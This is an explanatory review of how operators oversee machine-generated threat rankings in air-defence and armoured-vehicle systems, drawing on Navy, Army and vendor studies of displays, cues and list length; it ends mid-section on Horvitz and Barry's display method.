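# Human oversight of machine-generated threat rankings in military systems

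## What a machine threat ranking does and where the operator stands

Threat evaluation is the military task of judging which detected aircraft, vehicles or drones are dangerous, and which is most dangerous. Computers now do much of it. A program uses sensor data to score each object, and a screen shows the objects in order so that a person can decide what to engage first. The idea predates computers, and *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) traces it to wartime Britain, where servicewomen moved markers around a large map as radar reports came in, and commanders used the map to send fighters against bombers.

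Many automated systems are in service today, but their workings are mostly confidential (Truter, 2016, *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*). Outsiders know about the ranking largely from published designs and from manufacturers. Someone who is accountable for a shot presumably needs more from the screen than a sorted list, but it is not obvious whether they need more data on each object, fewer objects, a steadier order or a louder warning. The answer depends partly on what the machine computes and where in the process a person can intervene.

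### From radar contact to weapon

*Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes the chain of machines and people behind a battery of guns and missiles, such as one guarding an airfield, with South African ground-based air defence in mind. When an aircraft comes into range, a radar detects it. Software joins successive detections, often from several sensors, into a track, meaning one object that the system follows over time. Each track carries cues, the data that people and programs use to judge it, such as speed, altitude and origin. A sensor operator can filter what each sensor passes on.

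The system then identifies the track by sending a coded challenge that friendly aircraft should answer correctly, and by checking the flight path against the safety lanes and prohibited zones in force. An officer called the air picture manager reviews the result and can change it, for example by marking the track hostile or correcting the aircraft type. Typically only tracks labelled "unknown" or "hostile" go on to threat evaluation. A hostile aircraft labelled "friendly" is therefore left out of the ranking, and an operator cannot find it there however carefully they read the list.

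The computer gives each remaining track a threat rating, a score for how dangerous it appears, and sorts the tracks into a priority list, used mainly by the fire control officer. Another program proposes which weapon should engage which track. It can work down the list and give each track the best weapon still free, or it can consider all the tracks together. In Truter's description, the program looks for the allocation that leaves the threats the smallest combined chance of survival, weighting each threat by its rating. A mistaken rating therefore affects the shots the program proposes.

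The engagement decision, whether to use a weapon against a particular target, comes last. Roux and van Vuuren report that under South African doctrine, a proposed engagement should go ahead only if the fire control officer manually sends an engagement order. The order goes to the operator of a gun or missile unit, who tracks the target, judges whether the shot is possible, and fires or reports that the unit cannot comply. The officer can also send a warning order earlier, so that the unit starts tracking before anyone has decided to fire.

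The fire control officer has the most room to act. This officer can look at the cues behind a rating, question a track's identity (and typically has the authority to overrule the air picture manager), and withhold the order. In the design that Roux and van Vuuren proposed a year later, the officer can also choose which rating methods feed the list, and can disregard or override a rating. The operator at the weapon has a narrower choice, because the order already specifies a target chosen with the help of the ranking.

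### Capability, intent and four invented tracks

Designers usually base a threat rating on capability and intent. Capability is the power to do damage. Roux and van Vuuren include in it an aircraft's weapons and sensors, the size of its formation and its closeness to the defended asset, which is what the battery protects. Intent is the will to do damage. No sensor measures it, so a system has to infer it from cues such as heading, speed and altitude, the use of a fire-control radar, or manoeuvres that look like evasion. This is difficult because a lost pilot and an attacking pilot can follow the same flight path, the relevant evidence may be spread over a wide area and a long time, and human purposes are hard to model.

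The simplest method in Roux and van Vuuren's design only flags an aircraft, for instance when it enters a prohibited zone or its speed departs sharply from its own average. The flag can trigger an alert that interrupts the operator, but it cannot show which of two flagged aircraft is the greater threat. To compare them, the design uses measures from 0 to 1 of how soon an aircraft could reach the asset, how directly it is heading there, and how close it would pass. Where there are several assets, the program multiplies the aircraft's rating against each one by that asset's priority and adds the results. An aircraft heading for a minor bridge then ranks below an identical one heading for a command post, because someone gave the command post a higher priority before the battle.

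Four tracks near the airfield show how much depends on the method. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real system. Time to arrival is range divided by speed, on the cautious assumption that every track could turn straight for the airfield. The weighted score adds three parts:

score = 0.3 × urgency + 0.3 × heading + 0.4 × capability

Urgency is 1 minus t/600, where t is the time to arrival in seconds. Heading is the cosine of the angle between the track's course and the direct line to the airfield, so it is 1 for a track flying straight in and 0 for one crossing at a right angle. Capability is a value the designer set for each type of object.

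| Track | Range | Speed | Time to arrival | Urgency | Heading | Capability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, light aircraft | 6 km | 50 m/s | 120 s | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| B, fighter-bomber | 60 km | 250 m/s | 240 s | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| C, transport aircraft | 36 km | 200 m/s | 180 s | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| D, cruise missile | 72 km | 240 m/s | 300 s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

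The order is A, C, B, D by time to arrival and D, B, A, C by weighted score. The cruise missile (D) moves from last place to first, and the light aircraft (A) drops from first to third. Both orders have some merit. Arrival time shows which decision will expire soonest, and an officer who works through D and B first may leave track A too late if it turns out to be hostile. But an officer who works strictly by arrival time spends the first minutes on two aircraft that are probably harmless.

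A small change in the weights can also change which threat ranks first. Moving a tenth of the weight from capability to urgency puts B ahead of D, 0.81 to 0.80. A list that gives only the order doesn't show how close they are, since the gap between first and second place (0.01) looks the same as the gap between second and third (0.37). A weapon-assignment program that uses the ratings as weights does account for the size of the gaps, so the officer may see less information than the program uses to propose the shot.

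The ranking changes as new sensor data arrives. The update interval, the time between refreshes of the displayed ranking, depends in part on the sensors. Roux and van Vuuren give typical figures of ten seconds for a long-range surveillance radar and a second or less for a short-range one. If track C turns towards the airfield between two refreshes, its score jumps from 0.33 to 0.63 and it moves above A in the ranking. The officer sees the order change and has to work out why.

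### Written rules and trained models

Every ranking in the table is rule-based, meaning that people wrote down the rules and the weights. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) shows one way to get the weights. Experts compare six criteria (range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack) in pairs, fifteen in all, and judge how much more one criterion in each pair counts than the other. The analytic hierarchy process, a standard technique, turns those judgements into weights. The program then defines two hypothetical targets, one with the highest value on every criterion and one with the lowest, and ranks each real target by how near it is to the first and how far it is from the second.

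This work shows that a program can compute a threat ranking, but it leaves open whether an operator could use the ranking well, because the simulated command system runs without any human intervention. Its treatment of intent also limits what it can show about oversight. Intent enters the calculation as a ready-made label, such as "strike" or "surveillance", so the hardest judgement has already been made outside the calculation.

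One advantage of rule-based rankings is that the officer can see the weights and question them. If track D leads, the officer can trace its whole score to urgency (0.15), heading (0.30) and capability (0.40).

In a learned ranking, a model trained on data produces the scores or the classifications behind them. In one of the two kinds of learned ranking, a learned classifier feeds fixed rules. Suppose a neural network supplies the object types in the table and mistakes the light aircraft for a cruise missile. Track A's capability rises from 0.20 to 1.00, and its score from 0.47 to 0.79. The officer can still inspect the arithmetic, which is correct, but the label is wrong, and the officer has to check the image or the radar return to catch the error.

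The other machine produces the threat score itself. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) built a neural network that takes in 26 criteria, from distance and speed to the weather, and returns a single number without a breakdown. They list the network's black-box nature among its weaknesses.

Their account also shows how hard it is to find training data for such a model. They collected 223 targets from 56 published studies, which supplied only 1,552 of the 5,798 values that the table needed. They estimated the other 4,246, partly from targets with similar threat scores. They also constructed the score that the network had to reproduce, taking the geometric mean of the published score and a weighted total of the criteria. On targets held out of training, the network's output correlated with that score at 0.96.

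This is a good result for copying a scoring method, but it is not evidence that the scores were right, because the procedure never compares them with what an aircraft went on to do. There was also no agreed human ranking to check them against. When Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank twenty types of target, the answers differed widely. A model trained on the average of such answers will give a consistent ranking, but the ranking will not show the operator that the experts disagreed.

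### A present-day case: DigitalCrew

The French defence company Thales makes DigitalCrew, a software package meant to relieve armoured vehicle crews who have too many screens. Thales's Stewart Macpherson told Cranny-Evans (2026), in *From man to machine*, that the British Army's Ajax reconnaissance vehicle carries 28 sensors. Thales estimates in *Why computing power, as much as platform design, determines armoured vehicle lethality* that a crew can actively watch perhaps two camera feeds.

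DigitalCrew combines conventional techniques with machine learning. Its object detection uses conventional mathematics to find hot or moving things and needs no training. Its tracking function keeps an aiming mark on an object the crew has selected, and the weapon follows. Another function stitches several camera views into one panorama. Object classification is the learned part. Neural networks label people, vehicles and drones and attach a confidence level to each label. These networks are mainly convolutional, a design suited to images, according to the magazine ESD (2025).

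In January 2026, Macpherson told Rozouvan (2026), in *IAV 2026*, that threat prioritisation was still in development and that Thales was working with British Army vehicle crews to understand how they decide to engage a target. In March, Cranny-Evans listed threat assessment among the potential uses of a group of tools at a low level of technical readiness. Cranny-Evans also wrote in the same article that the function that tracks several objects at once prioritises them, so some simple form of ordering may already exist, though the article doesn't explain its basis.

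Macpherson gives the fullest description of the planned tool in *Thales’ DigitalCrew® enables the modern soldier to fight faster and smarter*. The tool would take a trained model's classification of each object, such as a battle tank or a commercial vehicle, and assess the object by its type and by whether it is moving towards or away from the crew's vehicle. This sounds like written rules applied to the model's output, but Macpherson does not say whether rules or a second trained model would make the assessment. The difference matters a lot to a crew member who wants to know why a van has moved above a tank in the ranking.

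Old equipment is a further obstacle. Thales gives the example of a vehicle computer, built to a specification from the early 2010s, that runs classification at five or six frames a second, when a usable display needs 30 to 60. Thales has a commercial interest here, since it proposes that armies pay for regular computer replacements as a service. Still, an army can have detection and tracking in service for years before it has a ranking that depends on learned classification. DigitalCrew is past the demonstration stage. Janes (2025) reported that Thales was integrating it onto the German army's Boxer vehicles.

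### Confidence and control

A confidence level is useful only if the crew knows how far to believe it. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier labels a hundred objects "tank" at 80% confidence, about eighty of them should be tanks. If only sixty are, the system is overconfident, and a crew that believes the number will trust the system too much. Calibration is different from accuracy, and it is not enough on its own. A classifier that shows 80% beside every label and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the number doesn't help the crew tell correct labels from wrong ones because it is the same for both.

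A threat rating is harder to check in this way. The 0.85 for track D in the table is a sum of weighted parts, not the probability of an event. The most elaborate method in Roux and van Vuuren's design does produce a probability. For each combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, it multiplies the chance that the aircraft will attack, the chance that it will hit and the chance that a hit will destroy the asset. It then adds up the results, weighted by how likely each combination is. One could in principle compare this probability with outcomes, but that would take a large record of attacks and of approaches that did not end in an attack. The method also needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and doctrine, which Roux and van Vuuren describe as hard to obtain.

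How much a wrong rating matters depends on what happens if the person does nothing. A machine with a human in the loop cannot engage until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person stops it. If the officer freezes or is looking at another screen, only the second machine can fire.

Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, makes a finer distinction, with five levels of automation that Roux and van Vuuren describe. At the first level, the human does everything. At the second, the computer suggests options and the human selects one. At the third, the computer recommends one option and carries it out if the human consents. At the fourth, it selects an option and acts unless the human vetoes it. At the fifth, it acts alone. The third level corresponds to a human in the loop and the fourth to a human on the loop. South African air-defence doctrine calls for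 human consent, while naval systems that defend a ship against missiles often run fully automatically. Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" covers the earlier steps. An officer may have to approve every shot and still see only tracks that a program has filtered, labelled and sorted.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power over the use of force to be responsible for it. Its content is disputed, and theories and rules based on it differ on how much of each is enough.

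The settings from which the evidence comes differ most in the time available. Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026) reported that at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2026 Thales showed RapidStriker, a vehicle-mounted counter-drone weapon designed to act within 40 seconds from detection to engagement. The operator has only the part of those 40 seconds that the machines don't use. Nominating targets is slower. Analysts assemble images, intercepted signals and reports over hours or days, and software may rank buildings, vehicles or people for a commander who will decide later whether to strike.

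In both tasks, a person must accept or reject the items on a sorted list, but the consequences of taking time to check them are very different. If the officer at the airfield waits for a second source, the missile may arrive first. An analyst who waits may lose a moving target, but often has time to look for contrary evidence or consult a lawyer. An operator who fails to question a ranking in 40 seconds may have had no chance to, but that explanation is much weaker for someone who had an afternoon to review it.

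## Interviews, task analyses and rating studies of what operators need

The checks a person can make in 40 seconds, or in an afternoon, depend on what the designers put on the screen. Designers can decide what to show through elicitation, which means using interviews, task analyses or ratings to find out what information operators use and want. The fullest published work on threat rankings comes from the US Navy, which began studying the problem after two incidents in the late 1980s. The crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat, and the crew of USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for one.

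### Ways of asking

In an incident interview, an officer recounts a real event, such as an unidentified aircraft approaching the ship. The interviewer then goes back over the account with the officer, asking at each decision what they knew, what they expected to happen next and what would have changed their mind. This brings out cues that the officer might never list in answer to a general question. But the method relies on memory, and an officer who knows how the incident ended may recall the evidence as clearer than it was.

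Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for working out the thinking behind a job. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) applied it to anti-air warfare officers on a cruiser with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, to identify the decisions the officers make, the strategies they use and the cues they need. In *Designing for Performance*, Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993) used a similar approach to modify the operator's screen on AWACS, an airborne radar and command aircraft.

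In the stricter form of cognitive work analysis, the analyst asks what the work has to achieve and what constrains it before dividing the roles between people and machines. Means, Darling and Perron (2004), in *Applying Cognitive Work Analysis to Time Critical Targeting Functionality*, see no clear line between this approach and task analysis. But the difference matters when a new ranking would change the job, because current practice is then a poor guide to what the operator will need.

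Means and colleagues worked on software for finding and striking targets that will soon move or disappear. They broke the job into twelve goals, such as establishing what a target is or judging the risk of damage around it. For each goal, they listed the decisions someone has to make and the information each decision requires. They grouped the goals into three areas of work, which formed the basis of the display. With this method, a designer can explain why any item is on the screen by tracing it back to a decision.

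The analysis tends to produce more items than a screen can hold. Means and colleagues therefore had experts rate how critical each item was to the goal and how easily the user should be able to reach it. A vital item can be one click away if the operator needs it only once. The experts found the questionnaire too long, so the version for Air Force users covered stages of targeting instead of individual goals. The team expected more people to answer this version, but to give more general answers.

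In a storyboard review, operators look at drawings of a proposed screen, often arranged as the stages of a scenario, and say how they would use it. Some researchers have the operators build the scenario themselves, which shows what knowledge each stage requires. Drawings are easy to change, so officers can reject a bad idea before anyone programs it. But static drawings can't show a threat ranking updating in real time.

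In policy capturing, the researcher shows an officer many tracks with varying cues, collects a threat rating for each, and uses regression to estimate how much weight the officer gave each cue, instead of asking the officer directly. Suppose an officer rates four invented tracks from 1 to 7. Inside a commercial air route, a slow aircraft gets 2 and a fast one gets 3. Outside the route, the slow aircraft gets 5 and the fast one gets 6. High speed then adds one point to this officer's rating and being outside the route adds three, even if the officer said in an interview that speed matters most. If the last track had been rated 7, high speed would add two points outside the route but only one inside, and a single weight for speed would describe the officer's ratings badly. A real study needs far more than four tracks, because ratings are noisy and officers use many cues at once.

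### What naval officers asked for

The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), used interviews and drawings while developing its decision-support display. In 1992 Miller and colleagues interviewed air-defence officers in depth and proposed eight improvements. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher (2002) pick out four that bear on threat assessment. The display should show how typical an event is, let the officer compare rival explanations of a track, indicate how threatening the track appears and why, and put the relevant information beside the track.

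Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, then showed sixteen officers drawings of seven proposed display windows. The officers had an average of 18 years of service. Seven were commanding officers and nine were tactical action officers, who direct the fight from the ship's control room. Most first watched a video of their own performance in a simulated scenario. They compared versions of several windows, marked arguments for and against each version as crucial, important or negligible, and sorted cards naming the windows into piles from very useful to useless. Eleven then described how they would use the complete display.

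Nearly every argument was crucial to one officer and negligible to another. Rummel measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all raters put the items in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. The coefficient was 0.07 for the arguments about one version of the priority list and 0.14 for those about the other.

The officers also disagreed about how to order the list. One wanted tracks sorted by the last opportunity to engage them, as Aegis already did. Two wanted to combine the track's identity, the time before it could release its weapons and the last opportunity to engage it. Another thought automatic ranking was unrealistic because the range of a track's weapons is usually unknown, and preferred to select the tracks by hand. Another thought the sorting rule was unimportant because the window had room for every priority track. These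 officers would probably have disagreed about whether to sort the four airfield tracks by arrival time or by weighted score.

Rummel's officers were also wary of relying on intent, although earlier interviews had suggested that officers spend much of their effort on assessing it. Several said that in a crowded coastal area they would work harder on identifying a track. They found intent too hard to determine to base a decision on it, and they trusted a computer's guess about it even less than their own.

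One officer complained that priority lists had usually been too slow and never up to date. Rummel suggested balancing the number of factors in the ranking against processing time, and accepting an order that places the top tracks within one or two ranks of their correct positions. Computers are much faster now, but the list still can't be updated until new radar data arrives.

Officers had a similar complaint about alerts. Existing systems produced up to ten a minute, and users often switched the alerts off. Three-quarters of the officers preferred a window showing only the latest alert for each track to a running list of every alert. The window kept earlier alerts a click away. Several officers wanted to set the triggers themselves. The officers accepted a window with room for six alerts, which is the closest thing to a recommended length in these interviews, but they judged it from a still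 picture.

Officers generally wanted more information but disliked clicking buttons to get it. They also wanted to be able to check the machine's suggestions against the evidence, even if they seldom did so. Eleven officers compared two versions of an evidence list, and nine preferred the full version to a shorter one from which the program had removed evidence that fitted every explanation.

When Rummel asked the eleven officers how they would use the complete display, five said they would look at the evidence first and the priorities afterwards. Three would start from the machine's ranking or its recommended response and then look for support. The other three would hardly use the display, mainly because it drew attention to one track and away from the whole picture. Officers who form a view before looking at the ranking may catch a wrong rating more easily, because they can notice that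 it disagrees with their view, whereas those who start from the ranking have to look for reasons to doubt it.

### How officers judge a track

Experienced Navy personnel thought the display's method of ranking tracks was too simple. The Navy therefore paid for a series of studies of how people assess air threats, and Liebhaber and Feher summarise them. The participants had on average three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on Aegis ships. The researchers first did task analysis, then ran experiments, and then built a computer model.

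The researchers identified 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them to assess an aircraft. They weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six most heavily weighted cues were, in order, the country the aircraft had probably come from, its reply to the coded friend-or-foe challenge, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to a commercial air route, and the radar signals it gave off.

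Participants chose cues mainly according to the kind of aircraft they thought they were looking at. Someone who took a track for an airliner applied a set of expectations, which Liebhaber and Feher call a template. It included the cues to check, the expected range of values for each, and a starting level of threat. The better the data fitted the template, the lower the participant rated the threat. One unexpected value among the six main cues was often enough to change the rating. The number of cues a participant checked did not affect the rating, so people were not simply adding up evidence.

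When data conflicted with the template, participants showed no sign of switching to another one and instead fitted the data into it. In about 36% of such cases they offered a reason, either another cause for the reading or a guess at what the aircraft was doing. This is a problem if the officer is expected to catch a machine's mistakes. A learned classifier that labels a track "airliner" could give the officer a template before they have looked at any cues. The Navy studies did not test this, but an officer who starts from a wrong label may well explain away the evidence against it.

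The researchers turned their findings into a rule-based ranking model. It checks the six main cues first and stops if all six have expected values. If a cue has an unexpected value, the model lowers the template's fit by that cue's weight and checks the template's other cues until the fit returns to 100% or no cues remain. Each value also adjusts the threat rating, which runs from 1 to 7. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. These adjustments are based on experienced participants' judgments of how threatening particular values were. This method is close to policy capturing, but a policy-capturing study would infer the adjustments from ratings of whole tracks.

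The program's ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced participants and fell within the range of variation among the participants. They therefore account for about half the variation in the human ratings. The p-value of .022 matches a comparison over ten tracks. If there were only ten, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. The test also wasn't fully independent, because its data came from the same round of experiments that had established the importance of the cues. As with Taşdemir and Atan's neural network, a high correlation does not show that the ratings were right.

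### Seven guidelines for the display

From these studies, the earlier interviews and further talks with officers, Liebhaber and Feher drew up seven guidelines.

| Guideline | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| Open a window near a track when the officer selects it, with its threat rating, rating history and cues | Officers' preferences; Miller's interviews |
| Compute a threat rating and show it graphically, with the words High, Medium and Low in place of numbers | Officers' view that numbers look too precise; laboratory work on words, graphics and numbers |
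| Show how the rating has changed over time | Requests from users; Miller's interviews |
| List every cue the algorithm uses, with its current value | Miller's and Rummel's interviews |
| Put the most important cues first | Navy experiments on the weight of cues; research on how order affects judgement |
| Use bars to show how far each cue raises or lowers the rating | Officers' preferences; the finding that a few cues dominate |
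| Provide a separate priority list, from most to least threatening, with track number, bearing, aircraft type and threat rating | Officers' comments; Rummel's interviews |

The evidence varies in strength. The Navy's experiments provide direct evidence of which cues influence officers and the order in which officers use them. The programme never studied the rating history, and much of the remaining evidence comes from what officers said they would like.

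One argument for words over numbers is that officers told Liebhaber and Feher that threat ratings are fuzzy and that three levels were enough. The airfield example partly supports the officers, since the cruise missile led the fighter-bomber by only 0.01. If the designer divides the scale into thirds, both are High, the light aircraft (0.47) is Medium and the transport (0.33) is Low. After turning towards the airfield, the transport (now 0.63) is also Medium, but an officer who sees only the word can't tell that the transport has nearly reached High. Tracks at 0.66 and 0.67 would get different labels despite being almost equal. The rating history might make up for this, since Liebhaber and Feher draw it with all seven levels of the scale.

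Liebhaber and Feher are aware that some of the guidelines conflict. Putting the most important cues first suits the way officers work, but it may encourage them to stop after the first few. The bars partly remedy this by showing when a cue near the top has had little effect on the rating. A rule-based program can draw these bars from its own arithmetic, but a network like Taşdemir and Atan's does not produce the cue-by-cue breakdown that the bars require.

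Another aim was to produce a priority list that closely matches the lists people make. Such a list is easy to follow but less useful as a second opinion. If officers tend to overlook a cue or hold on to a wrong template, a program built to match their rankings may repeat the mistake, and their agreement with it will then be poor evidence that the ranking is right.

Liebhaber and Feher specify what the priority list should contain and in what order, but not how long it should be or how often it should update. In their design, the program recomputes the ratings as data arrives, which leaves open whether the displayed list should change each time. They acknowledge that their guidelines cover only content and that a usability study would have to settle the look and feel.

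### Where soldiers and engineers disagreed

Operators of THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, supervise a largely automatic process. In *Information Detail and Display Concepts for Critical Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense*, Markert, Knapp and Reynolds (1996) wanted to know which items should be most prominent in two of the system's display windows. The engagement queue lists incoming missiles, with ten items of information on each. The track amplification window shows 18 items about a single track before engagement and 25 afterwards.

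Researchers had previously rated such items by presenting them in pairs. Ten items make 45 pairs, but 25 make 300, which is too many for one session. Markert and colleagues instead gave each participant a sheet of paper with all the items and a situation to imagine, either routine monitoring or the arrival of new intelligence about the threat. For the queue, participants had 20 seconds to circle the three most useful items and cross out the three they could most easily do without. For the single track, they had 60 seconds to circle five and cross out five. A circle counted +1 and a cross −1, and an item was critical if its average score in a group reached 0.6.

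Five soldiers and a group of design engineers from the company Litton took part. The engineers' scores are multiples of one third, which suggests there were three engineers. The two groups' overall rankings of the main items in the queue compare as follows.

| Item in the engagement queue | Soldiers' rank | Engineers' rank |
|---|---|---|
| Asset threatened | 1 | 1 |
| Missile type | 2 | 4 |
| Threat priority | 3 | 6 (tied) |
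| Time to earliest launch | 4 | 6 (tied) |
| Time to last launch | 7 | 2 |
| Engagement status | 8 | 3 |
| Method of fire | 9 | 9 |
| Lower-tier coverage | 10 | 10 |

The engineers and the soldiers both cared most about what the missile was going to hit. They differed most over engagement status and the time left for a last launch, which the engineers put near the top and the soldiers near the bottom. Perhaps the engineers were thinking about what the system was doing and the soldiers about what the enemy was doing, but their reasons were not collected. In the window for a single track, the method of fire and the radar that supplied the data mattered more to the engineers, and the track's speed mattered more to the soldiers.

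The soldiers' answers also changed with the task. Their score for threat priority averaged zero during routine monitoring and 0.6 when new intelligence arrived. They ranked engagement status eighth in the queue but first in the window for a single track. An item can evidently be clutter in the queue but essential once the operator has selected a track, so a single importance rating for each item would have misled the designers.

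The groups are very small, so one soldier circling an item changes its score by 0.2. If five people marked ten items at random, each item would have about a 7% chance of reaching 0.6, so it would not be surprising if one of the ten did. Among the soldiers, only one item reached 0.6 during routine monitoring. Three did when the new intelligence arrived, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Markert and colleagues conclude that users should take part early in the design, and the results support this. Engineers relying on their own judgement would have given some of the best space in the queue to items that the soldiers were ready to cross out. It is less clear that the soldiers' choices would lead to better engagement decisions, because the participants did not make any such decisions in the study.

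### Armoured crews and autonomous weapons

Most of this research is over twenty years old and concerns rankings based on rules that people wrote, but the planned threat prioritisation in DigitalCrew would rest on learned classifications. Rozouvan reports that Thales's human-machine teaming group is working on it with the UK Ministry of Defence's Armoured Trials and Development Unit. The group is evaluating how people respond under pressure and heavy mental load to find out where algorithms could help. Macpherson said it was hard to say how much the software reduces the burden, and that the company wanted an objective answer. Macpherson thought an image with boxes drawn on it would just overwhelm the crew.

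This is the right kind of question to ask before settling the design. But the account comes only from the vendor, and it omits the number of crews, the interview method and the results, so it doesn't show whether British crews want the same things from a ranking as American naval officers did in the 1990s.

There is even less evidence on weapons that select their own targets. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, screened 642 publications for research on what influences an operator's decision to deploy such a weapon. They found none that directly examined how field operators make that decision, and most dealt with governance, design or development. They list organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands as gaps. The naval and missile-defence studies do not fill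 these gaps, because their participants judged tracks already on a screen. A person who deploys an autonomous weapon may have to decide before anyone knows which targets it will meet.

### What experts mean by control

Interviews can also show what people mean by a disputed term. In 2024 Dutch and Australian researchers interviewed twelve experts for about two hours each about meaningful human control, and published the results in 2025. Four of the experts worked in human factors, four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military. The researchers used the repertory grid, a technique devised by the psychologist George Kelly in the 1950s to study how people see the world.

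The interviewer presented three systems at a time and asked how control of two of them was alike and different from control of the third. The eight systems included an ordinary car, a remotely piloted Reaper drone, a loitering munition that hunts radars, and a software agent that spreads false stories online. An expert might answer that a person controls the Reaper continuously but the munition only before launch. "Timing of control" would then become a scale, and the expert would rate all eight systems on it from 1 to 5. The interviewer repeated the process with other sets of three until the expert had no new scales to offer.

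The twelve experts produced 156 scales, and the researchers grouped 111 of them into 17 common ones. Autonomy, destructiveness, timing of control and physical or virtual form came up most often, but no scale came up in all twelve interviews. The researchers measured the overlap between two experts by dividing the number of scales both had used by the number either had used. The average over all pairs was 0.18, about the same as if two experts each named ten scales and had three in common. The experts also did not always mean the same thing by the same word. Their ratings differed most on team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training.

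These interviews help explain why an engineer and a philosopher can both call for meaningful human control but have different systems in mind. A designer who wants to build control into a ranking would have to ask each of them what the operator should be able to do and when. The interviews don't show which cues to put beside a track, because only one participant came from the military and all of them compared whole systems rather than displays.

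### When people prefer what does not help them

The main weakness of elicitation is that people may prefer a display that they perform worse with. Human factors researchers call this preference-performance dissociation, and Andre and Wickens described it in 1995. In 1993, Bailey reviewed studies in which some users performed well with a system they disliked and others performed badly with one they liked. Bailey also reported two studies in which designers' preferences did not match users' measured performance, so relying on designers' opinions instead of operators' does not solve the problem.

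People may find it hard to notice the problem in themselves. A priority list resembles a recommender system, a program that suggests films or products, and most people cannot distinguish liking such a program's interface from choosing well with it. Rummel's officers generally favoured colour, but one noticed having overlooked a white alert in the example picture because it sat below yellow and red ones.

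Another fault in Rummel's ratings is that officers who found one version of a window very useful often called the other versions useless. This happened even with the priority list, whose two versions differed only in whether they showed a track's bearing or a label the user had typed in. Rummel attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting views. On this account, officers who had chosen one version marked down the alternative to justify their choice. A designer who relied on the low scores could have discarded a good window.

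The timing of ratings also matters. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective Ratings* (2000) describes an experiment that compared ratings given during a task with ratings given afterwards. People's confidence in their own accuracy, collected as they worked, better predicted their performance. Rummel's officers rated the windows before using them, and the THAAD soldiers rated items on paper.

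Defenders of elicitation can fairly reply that interviews find out what operators might need, and experiments then test whether it helps. After the interviews, the Navy tested the decision-support display with officers in simulated scenarios. Rummel warned that the ratings were subjective and used them to judge which windows deserved further testing. Without the interviews, an experimenter might never learn that officers care where an aircraft took off or how close it is to an air route, and might test a display that leaves both out.

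The objection also applies more to some of the evidence than to the rest. Liebhaber and Feher's figure of 6 to 13 cues and the finding that people kept their templates both describe what people did when assessing tracks. The choice of words over numbers rests much more on officers' stated preferences. But even behaviour only shows how people work under present conditions. An officer who checks six cues may need only six, or may not have had time to check more.

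It is particularly hard to settle how long the list should be and how often it should update by asking officers. An officer can look at a drawing and say whether twelve lines seem too many. But researchers have to measure officers at work with a list that changes to find out whether the extra lines delay the decision about the top track, or whether a change in the order makes officers lose their place.

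## Experiments on how many threats to show

A longer priority list is more likely to include the track that matters most, but it takes longer to check. Most experiments on this trade-off vary something other than the list's length, such as how brightly low-rated tracks appear on the map.

### One, three or five entries

Suppose that the most dangerous track is first on the list 80% of the time, in the top three 95% of the time and in the top five 98% of the time. Suppose also that an officer needs three seconds to check each entry and always chooses correctly if the most dangerous track is on the list, but has to check the whole list before choosing because the choice depends on comparing the tracks.

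With a fixed deadline, the best list is the longest one the officer can finish. Five seconds is enough time for one entry, which gives an 80% chance of finding the track. Ten seconds is enough for three entries (95%), and fifteen is enough for five (98%).

Often there is no sharp deadline, and an engagement just becomes less likely to work as the threat gets closer. Suppose the chance that it works falls in a straight line to zero over a window of T seconds. For a list of n entries:

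chance of success = chance that the list includes the track × (1 − 3n/T)

| Window (T) | One entry | Three entries | Five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 70% | 61% | 39% |
| 40 seconds | 74% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 minutes | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| 10 minutes | 80% | 94% | 96% |

Showing one entry is best if the window is shorter than 41 seconds, three if it is between 41 and 205 seconds, and five if it is longer. The second and third entries together add 15 percentage points and take six seconds to read. The fourth and fifth take another six seconds but add only 3 points, so they are worth reading only when there is plenty of time.

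These results depend heavily on the assumption that the officer reads the whole list. If the officer can recognise the real threat on sight and stop there, a longer list never does worse than a shorter one, because the officer reads the extra entries only when the earlier ones were wrong. Experiments therefore have to measure whether officers stop early, as well as how fast they read.

The percentages also refer only to the single most dangerous track. If four aircraft attack at once, a list of three leaves out at least one of them, however good the ranking is.

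### The value of showing one more thing

Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, apply similar reasoning to any item on a screen. They developed the method in the 1990s for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from the ground. If an engine malfunctioned during a burn, an engineer might have to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect the fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping early could leave it short of the speed it needed. The computer already had the relevant data and could easily display them, but the engineer needed time to read them.

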